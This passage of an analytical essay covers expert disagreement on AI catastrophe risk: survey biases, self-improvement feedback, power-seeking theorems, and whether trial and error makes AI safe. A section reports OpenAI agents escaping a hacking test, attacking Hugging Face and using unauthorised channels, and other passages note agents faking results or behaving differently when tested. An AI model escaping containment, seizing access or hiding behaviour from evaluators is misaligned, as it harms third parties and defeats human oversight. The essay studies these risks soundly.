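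Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran the largest survey, with more than 4,000 respondents. Asked an open question about their concerns, only 3 per cent named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio. Tech Brew (2025) reported, apparently from the same survey, that 51 per cent thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI. It also reported that four in ten disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent agreed.

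The 3 per cent need not contradict AI Impacts' results, because the two teams asked about different things. A person who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent can still worry most about misinformation, because she is certain it will occur. AI Impacts found much the same order of worries when it asked about the next thirty years. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly set goals.

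"Catastrophe" can also mean something far short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Because a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, that 10 per cent is not comparable with the 10 per cent from AI Impacts.

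*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This was almost certainly a survey by Cybernews, an online security news site, and is separate from those above. Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* says the respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most powerful models down and 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt, about 55 per cent in total. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or higher.

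Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 people at random, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, so the true share in favour of slowing or stopping could easily be below half. The result also can't be treated as a rise from the 34 per cent who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, because both the people and the question were different.

### Who answers

Between 79 and 90 per cent of the people AI Impacts invites don't take part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm.

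An extreme case shows how much survey results can depend on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' main question. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

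AI Impacts has done more than most pollsters to limit selection bias. Its 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and it paid respondents $50 to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 95 per cent of those who answered a first question finished the survey, so few people quit when extinction came up. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 5 per cent, the same as respondents overall.

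This last check rules out the version of the objection in which committed worriers produced the 5 per cent figure, since the figure remains when they are excluded. It is weaker evidence against the other version, in which researchers who find speculation about the future silly delete emails about the future of AI. AI Impacts asked people who declined in 2024 to say why, but only a dozen did. Two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, and one of those two objected that long-term risks get attention at the expense of present ones.

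Some of the known gaps in participation lower the survey's estimates of the risk instead. People who did their first degree in Asia were less likely to take part in 2023, and those who did gave higher estimates. Women were also less likely to take part and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the population surveyed.

In the 2023 survey, about 1,300 published researchers put the extinction risk at 5 per cent or more. Grace has said that one purpose of the survey was to test the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and 1,300 is enough to disprove that claim, whatever the 17,000 who did not respond think. The true median is less certain. It would be zero if everyone who did not respond would have answered zero, and no check can strictly exclude that.

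The fall in the response rate from 15 to 10 per cent is a bigger problem for the latest result, because the median doubled in the same round and part of that increase may come from a change in who answered. Portfolio adds that staff of the frontier labs are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind, put it at about half. But Palisade Research, the organisation behind the interviews, acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

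### Who pays

Open Philanthropy and other funders close to effective altruism have supported AI Impacts, and Bostrom's Oxford institute was responsible for the survey of 2012 and 2013. Critics may reasonably ask whether the donors' beliefs influenced the results. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of what she raises goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. In 2022 she also sent invitations under different affiliations, including Oxford, Bostrom's institute and MIRI, and saw no systematic difference in who replied, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

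Her first answer overlooks that money may be easy to find because the funders like the work. Still, AI Impacts publishes results that don't suit the movement. In 2024, equal shares of respondents (34 per cent each) wanted faster and slower progress, and more worried about deepfakes than about misaligned AI.

Funding influences which questions get asked. People who feared extinction paid for a survey with several questions about it, so there are now many numbers on the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues, who study science and its place in society, let respondents name their own concerns, and hardly any mentioned extinction. An open question probably understates worries that aren't at the front of people's minds, while a direct question may produce a number from someone who had never thought about the subject before.

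### Wording

The 2022 and 2023 results are the clearest sign that respondents don't have settled probabilities. In both years, one group was asked how likely "future AI advances causing human extinction" was, and gave a median of 5 per cent. Another group was asked only about extinction caused by people failing to control an AI system, and gave a median of 10 per cent. The first question covers every case in the second, plus others such as a war fought with AI weapons, so its probability must be at least as high. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong apparently makes disaster easier to imagine.

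The wording of the question affects forecasts of dates even more. AI Impacts asks some people when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. In 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task by 2047, but AI Impacts reports a date of 2116 for occupations. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round. The claim that researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s uses the forecast for tasks and omits the one for occupations, which is around the end of the century.

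The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then have to fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and combine hundreds of curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require several judgement calls.

Some critics suspect that when people say 5 per cent they mean "small". In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would have typed 0 or 1, and that it's hard to see how they would arrive at 5. That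 is a good reply about the median, but it doesn't explain why the format made such a difference in Karger's study, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI researchers.

### Does building AI help anyone to forecast it?

Predicting what the world will do with a neural network takes different skills from training one. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on governments, companies and armies, and a computer-vision researcher knows no more about these than other people do. The report on the 2023 survey warned that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", in a passage that Gizmodo quoted.

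AI researchers have a mixed record of forecasting technical progress. In 2016 AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds that AI would write a good high-school essay by 2026 and a bestselling novel by 2049. ChatGPT was writing such essays in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents brought forward by more than a decade their date for machines that beat humans at every task. A shift that large in about a year means their earlier forecasts can't have been very reliable.

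In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of argument hardly changed either group's mind. When the institute checked some of the short-term questions in 2025, it found that the superforecasters had predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that year. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6 per cent. Both groups underestimated AI, and neither can have a record of predicting human extinction.

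Experts also disagree too much for all of them to be well informed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a 2025 panel on whether AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. The probability of extinction is a less precise question, and its answer depends on much more than the technology itself.

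### What has moved since 2016

The forecast dates have changed most. In 2016 researchers gave even odds that machines would beat humans at every task within 45 years, and in December 2024 they gave even odds that this would happen within 18. Support for safety research has also grown. About half of respondents in 2016 thought society should give it more priority, compared with 69 per cent in 2022 and 72 per cent in 2024, although the field had grown enormously in the meantime.

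Estimates of the danger moved much less. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the date by which they expected human-level machines moved 14 years earlier over that period. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, became alarmed when their own forecasts shortened. The increase in 2024 may be the start of a change, or may only reflect a few people raising their estimates from 5 to 10 per cent in a survey that fewer people answered.

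Researchers remain divided about what to do. In 2024, AI Impacts asked them which global rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years. About a third chose a faster rate, an equal share chose a slower one, and 29 per cent chose the current rate, though the share who wanted much slower progress had risen from 5 to 9 per cent. They answered nineteen months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

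## On which arguments do researchers disagree, and on which do they agree?

Two researchers who have read the same papers can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and 30 per cent. They usually disagree on at least one of five questions: whether present methods can produce superintelligence, whether AI that improves AI would make progress ever faster, whether a capable system would seek power, whether people can make AI safe by trial and error, and what counts as evidence about systems nobody has built. Others agree on all five but disagree about how much caution a small probability of catastrophe justifies.

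### Can present methods reach superintelligence?

LeCun's best-known technical argument against language models is that their errors accumulate. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a small probability *e* of making the answer wrong, and the model can never recover from an error. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is right is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, this is 37 per cent after 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. In 2023 LeCun concluded that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign. He also thinks text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text.

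LeCun's formula is correct, but models can recover from mistakes. Developers now train them to reason at length before answering, and the models often notice and correct their own errors. An agent that writes a program can also run it, read the error message and try again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people get 8 to 40 hours, though the models still do badly at complex debugging. They could not have beaten people at the optimisation problems if their errors had compounded as the formula implies.

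Overall progress has also been fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher on it than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Based on the past relation between computing power and scores, a developer using the old methods would have needed roughly twelve times as much computing power to get the same gain.

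Gary Marcus argues instead that networks trained on text learn statistical patterns without building a dependable model of the world. In 2022 he pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. The psychologist Steven Pinker also doubted that larger models would get past such failures. Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger in the rationalist community, replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-4 could add the trophies and GPT-5 could do harder problems. He adds that an unreleased OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which is OpenAI's own claim. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a good reason why it should level off just below human ability.

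Pinker is right that nobody knows where AI ability will level off, but this also means nobody can show that it will level off far above human ability. AI's wins in competitions don't refute his other point, that any intelligence is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. For example, a system cleverer than every biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow.

LeCun and Marcus can also reply that size alone did not produce the gains. Developers added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and connected the models to code interpreters and other tools. Marcus, who has long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, considers the second change a vindication. This reply is a fair account of what happened, but it is weak reassurance because it suggests that when a method reaches a limit, companies find something to add. The AAAI panel's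 finding that most researchers doubted "scaling up current approaches" is similarly ambiguous, since the approaches current in March 2025 were already out of date a year later.

The sceptics have therefore been wrong in most of their specific predictions about what language models would never do. They could still be right about tasks whose answers nobody can check quickly, because this kind of training depends on checking answers.

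### Would AI that improves AI run away?

Good's intelligence explosion would die down if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI's ability to find them. Cunningham and his co-authors, most of them economists, work out how strong the feedback would have to be to sustain the explosion.

Their test is whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model it would if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

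*(growth in algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth in research effort) × (proportional gain in research effort per point of AI capability) × (points of capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1*

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. In the estimates the paper uses, efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. The last number is about 6.5, because the Epoch index has risen by about 6.5 points each time computing power grew by a factor of 2.7 (one natural-log unit), and the paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

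Nobody has measured this directly. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and in early 2025 the benefit of such tools was close to zero. If productivity rose fourfold while the index rose 16 points, each point corresponds to a compounded gain of about 9 per cent. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made the staff about ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not strong enough to sustain itself yet, though it seems to be getting stronger.

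In this model, AI can more than double the pace of progress even when the loop is below the threshold for a runaway. With 9 per cent per point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. If a lab hires enough people to raise research effort by 1 per cent, algorithms eventually improve by 1 per cent. The better models then add another 0.56 per cent, that gain adds 0.31 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent.

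The threshold is also less certain than a single figure suggests. The paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and its result changes a lot depending on which one is used, as this calculation shows with everything else held constant.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain per point needed for a runaway |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 15% |
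| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point is enough. But the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. In one influential study of experienced programmers in early 2025, AI slowed them down. If the real gain was twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, each point added only about 4 per cent, less than the gain needed in any row of the table. The last few of the 16 points may also have added much more than the first few, which an average would not show.

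Other figures from the labs suggest that AI's contribution is growing quickly. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Stan cites Anthropic's figure that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. None of these figures measures how much faster the research went, and engineers may now approve far more code than they used to write, including code that the project doesn't need.

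The main argument against runaway AI progress is that bottlenecks would slow it. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments and other work besides final training runs, so a thousand brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements that are easy to test, then slows down until it gets better at the rest.

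A runaway could also be narrow. AI might become superhuman at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as optimising programs and proving theorems, but remain mediocre at running a hospital. According to the paper, a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow one would be less frightening, but it could still make AI superhuman at finding security holes, because a computer can check those results too.

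Forecasters give an acceleration a non-negligible chance. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters whether the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. The question is empirical, and the labs could greatly reduce the uncertainty by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour.

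### Would a capable system seek power?

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article telling readers not to fear the Terminator. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce this drive any more than horns do. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the argument that followed in the comments.

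Stuart Russell answered with a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. Russell wrote that the robot needs "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions" to do this, because the result is just mathematics.

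LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself.
2. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would keep a way of adding terms to the objective when the machine did something they had not foreseen.
4. Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
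5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first reply works for errands but not for a job that never ends, such as running a company. Russell disputed the second by citing LeCun's remark that Facebook, LeCun's employer, no longer maximised clicks. Russell argued that it had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, and that the people who chose them were not stupid. LeCun thought this unremarkable, since the designers had made a mistake, noticed the side effects and corrected it. They were really disagreeing about LeCun's third reply, which assumes that the machine will let people change its objective.

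Zador objected that disabling people is rarely the best plan, because people retaliate. Both men could be right, depending on the risk of retaliation. Suppose the person has a 1 per cent chance of switching the robot off. If pressing the button carries no risk, it raises the chance of coffee from 99 to 100 per cent, so the robot should press it. If pressing it brings a 2 per cent chance that somebody destroys the robot, leaving the person alone is better. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he wanted to prevent.

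Yoshua Bengio, who was then much less worried than he is now, mediated. He thought the argument depended on whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values, and suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving it while Russell was not. He also worried that someone greedy for power might build an AI without safeguards, even if good ones were available.

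LeCun wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world. Until someone did, he said, the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels. This argument is weaker now that companies sell agents that routinely invent such strategies, though not always well.

In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later complained that nobody in the exchange had asked the right question, which was how likely power-seeking is to be the best plan. He said Russell had shown that it can be and Zador had shown that it need not be.

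#### Three times in four

Suppose a system can either shut down or keep running, and that running lets it pick any of three further outcomes. Nobody knows the system's goal, so each of the four outcomes is given a random value. Each is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best one time in four and staying on is best three times in four. If staying on leads to 99 outcomes instead of three, it is best 99 times in 100. The system stays on because most of the outcomes it might value require it to, even though it places no value on survival itself.

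The result doesn't depend on how the values are drawn. Any four different numbers, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these put the largest number on shutdown, and the other 18 put it on A, B or C.

Turner, Smith and colleagues generalised this reasoning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. They worked with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. A reward function assigns a reward to each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

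They defined the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could earn from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose one of two others and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three to choose from, the power is 3/4, so power rises with the number of options.

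The theorem concerns two groups of final outcomes, where the larger group contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled. If any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will find its best outcome in the larger group at least as often as in the smaller one. Shutdown usually leads to one inescapable state, so avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. The game ends if a ghost catches him, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open, so a player with almost any goal would avoid the ghosts, even if it cared nothing about the score.

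This proves that the tendency doesn't come from imagining machines as people, which had been one of the sceptics' main suspicions. But the theorem is about optimal agents, and real ones are not optimal. It also gives every permutation of the rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose the tasks and reward the behaviour they like. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

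Later work removed the first limit but not the second. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to agents that are not optimal, if changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies it to trained systems only "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. Turner himself has argued that they often don't. In his view, reward strengthens whatever habits produced it, and training can leave a system with habits that have little to do with maximising reward.

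Training might make power-seeking rarer than the theorem suggests, if people consistently penalise it. Training might also make power-seeking more common, since an agent does better on long tasks if it keeps its access and avoids interruption. The theorem shows that nobody should assume safety by default, but experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger and how likely power-seeking is.

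### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their hacking test, attacked Hugging Face and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. According to Stan, about 1,200 agents were involved in the escape. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents reached internal credentials and five customer datasets that seemed related to the test material. Hugging Face found no sign that its users had received altered software.

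OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives two partial explanations. The models were running "under reduced safeguards", and they also did things that were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", including communicating through unauthorised channels.

The reduced safeguards fit LeCun's view that bad engineering was to blame. Dubach makes this point more carefully, noting that the incident involved a whole system of tools, permissions, network connections and monitoring. He warns against treating a count of actions as proof of a rogue AI. Willison (2026) cites the engineer Martin Alderson, who observed that Hugging Face runs so much untrusted code that it is unusually easy to attack. Willison was puzzled that OpenAI did not notice what was happening. The title of Alderson's post raises the possibility of "a very bad marketing stunt", but that would fit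 poorly with what OpenAI has since disclosed.

People who blame misaligned goals, such as Christiano, point out that the agents used the opportunity to attack another company, which nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI had asked them to solve a test, and they gained access to more computers because it was useful for that task. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it involved no survival instinct or hatred of humans.

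Bad containment explains how the agents could get out, but not why they tried. But their behaviour is weaker evidence about AI in general than it looks, because people had selected and instructed these agents to break into things. An accounting agent that broke into another company to finish a spreadsheet would be more worrying.

More information could settle much of this disagreement. Investigators could give the same models other kinds of tasks, restore the safeguards, state the limits more clearly and see how often the behaviour comes back. The engineering explanation would become more likely if the behaviour disappeared under clear instructions, and the other explanation would if it persisted or the models learned to hide it. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called on the company to publish far more detail, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more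 details*. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The problem is therefore not confined to one badly built sandbox, but we can't tell how common it is because nobody has counted the occasions on which agents behaved well.

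### Can people make AI safe by trial and error?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to become safe in a similar way to aircraft, which engineers learned to make safe partly by investigating crashes. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the paper quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done.

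"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. After a model is invented, someone has to turn it into useful products, and people have to reorganise their work around them. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. Businesses also hesitate to use an unreliable system where mistakes are expensive, so an AI has to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone gives it important ones. The paper argues that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to be dangerous would fail in the minor jobs first, and its makers would fix it or lose their customers.

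For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor don't think safety depends on giving AI perfect goals. People can limit what a system may do, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, as they do with other machines. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience against catastrophes, meaning that society should strengthen its defences so that it can absorb surprises. They argue that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make matters much worse. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave fewer people working on defences.

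*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. The underlying objection is that trial and error works only if people notice the errors and survive them. A system that behaves well in minor jobs because it can tell it is being watched would pass the test that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. If AI research speeds up, a system's successors may also be in use before anyone understands its failures.

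The evidence on speed partly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Inside the labs, though, adoption has been extremely fast, with a 100-fold increase at OpenAI in six months. Slow adoption by cautious customers also gives little protection against a system that does its damage before release. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

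The attack can also be seen as an example of trial and error working. People survived it, investigated it and published a good deal about it, and Stan notes that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models. But by then the agents had spent days inside another company's systems. Resilience also has a practical problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for resilience as the alternative to restricting what companies can release, but concedes that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for it.

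The two camps disagree less about where AI is heading than their titles suggest. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan as expecting gradual progress to something like AGI over the next few decades, and reasonably questions whether "normal" is the right word for that. If this reading is right, the main disagreement is about how much time people will have to learn. I think trial and error will handle most of AI's failures, but is a poor plan for the few that people might not get to correct.

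### What counts as evidence?

LeCun prefers to build a system and see what goes wrong, while Russell wants a theory first. One commenter on *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and more* thought Russell had to show why a theory is necessary this time, when machine learning has done so well without one. The obvious answer is that experiments are a bad way to discover mistakes you can make only once. But theory without experiments has a poor record. Much of the early work on AI risk described programs whose goals somebody had written down, and the AI that companies built doesn't work like that.

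Sceptics often cite the record of past scares. In a public debate in Toronto in 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued alongside LeCun that AI was not an existential threat. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that she called the worry "ungrounded speculation" and pointed out that earlier fears of technology had been overblown. Alexander uses the same kind of argument against Pinker, whose doubts about each generation of models turned out to be wrong. A record of bad predictions is a reason to place less trust in the people who made them, but it can't show whether this particular fear is justified. The record also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

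The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi complain of "speculative non-fiction about AGI" in a passage that beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) quotes. They compare the AGI of these forecasts to an alchemist's universal solvent, which dissolves every human institution it touches. The comparison fits some of the genre, because stories about superintelligence tend to leave out economists, voters and regulators, who will affect what happens. The AI Futures Project objects to the opposite habit of labelling a risk "speculative" and then giving it low priority, since a risk that is hard to measure can still be large.

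Tests of current models are the obvious compromise, but both capability and safety scores can mislead. Narayanan warns in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, that testing a model doesn't reveal whether products based on it will be useful. A high score can therefore exaggerate the effect on the economy. A good score on a safety test can also mislead if the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

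This last possibility makes the worry hard to refute. Somebody who expects a treacherous turn can interpret bad behaviour as a warning and good behaviour as concealment. An argument deserves less confidence if no observation could count against it. But people who worry about AI also make claims that others can check, for example that more capable models will cheat more skilfully, or that penalising the cheating will partly teach models to hide it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have also tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Both sides could write down what they expect from the next generation of models before it comes out.

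The argument over evidence has narrowed since 2019 because researchers now have agents to experiment on. LeCun had asked for "a hint of a beginning of a design", and such a design now exists. However, experiments on these weaker agents cannot fully show how a system able to overpower everyone would behave.

### How much caution does a small probability deserve?

Most of these disputes are about facts, such as whether present methods will produce superintelligence and whether one point on the Epoch index is worth more or less than 15 per cent in research productivity. Researchers may never get good enough data to settle them, but they know what sort of data would help.

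Researchers could agree on Bengio's figure of 99.9 per cent and still disagree about whether to accept the remaining risk. If failure meant extinction, a 0.1 per cent risk to 8 billion people would amount to 8 million expected deaths. Russell could call that intolerable. LeCun could reply that people have never demanded certainty from a new technology, and that delay also leads to deaths if AI would have cured diseases. No experiment on a language model could settle this, because they would be disagreeing about what risks some people may impose on others, and how far to trust such a small number.

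Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe what they see as the median outcome, and they don't attach probabilities to the alternatives. A reader could accept their median and still want strong precautions against the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. They would reply that, unlike insurance, the precautions are themselves dangerous, because a government with enough power to stop AI research everywhere might abuse that power. So the dispute is partly factual, because it depends on what the precautions would do.

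Researchers who disagree about how much caution is warranted often argue as if they disagreed about facts. Opponents of precautions find it easier to say that superintelligence is impossible than to say that a 1 per cent risk is acceptable, and supporters find it easier to say that disaster is likely than to defend expensive measures against an unlikely one. This may be partly why both sides sound more certain than their evidence justifies.

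### What they agree on

Near the end of the 2019 exchange, LeCun listed some points on which he thought he and Russell might agree. He said that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He also said there should be an easy way to teach a machine better behaviour by interacting with it. Zador agreed that aligning a machine's values with people's is important and unsolved. LeCun said the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with objectives nobody can change.

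Hardly anyone in the field now disputes that designers misspecify objectives or that systems exploit the mistakes. Researchers also agree that today's models are unreliable. Marcus has argued this for years, and the labs' own reports describe models that outperform experts at one task and fail at another that looks easier.

Researchers also agree that misuse is a danger. Bengio raised it in a 2019 exchange as a danger that doesn't require superintelligence. LeCun wrote in the same exchange that failures to control governments and corporations were a more immediate existential threat than AI. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misuse alongside accidents and arms races. The September 2026 paper by Hinton, Bengio and others lists a weakening of the checks on power as one of three main risks.

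Finally, they agree that developers should test powerful systems in environments that can contain them. LeCun complained that OpenAI's sandboxes leaked. METR similarly complained that the industry's investigations don't go deep enough or involve enough outsiders. Researchers who think extinction is a fantasy and those who expect it within ten years could work on fixing the same test environment.

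## Does concern about superintelligence draw attention away from present harms?

LeCun, Marcus and Narayanan each dispute a step in the argument about superintelligence. Many AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitative working conditions, object instead that talk of extinction shifts other people's priorities away from these harms. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), before ChatGPT's release, said that stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing problems. One said that Bostrom and Tegmark tell wonderful stories, which makes their subject easy to talk about but doesn't make it the greatest risk.

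The distraction objection combines several claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about harms that are already happening.
- Donors and researchers put money and careers into superintelligence that would otherwise go to present harms.
- Legislators spend their limited time on hypothetical disasters.
- Talk of what "the AI" might do takes the blame off the companies that build and sell it.
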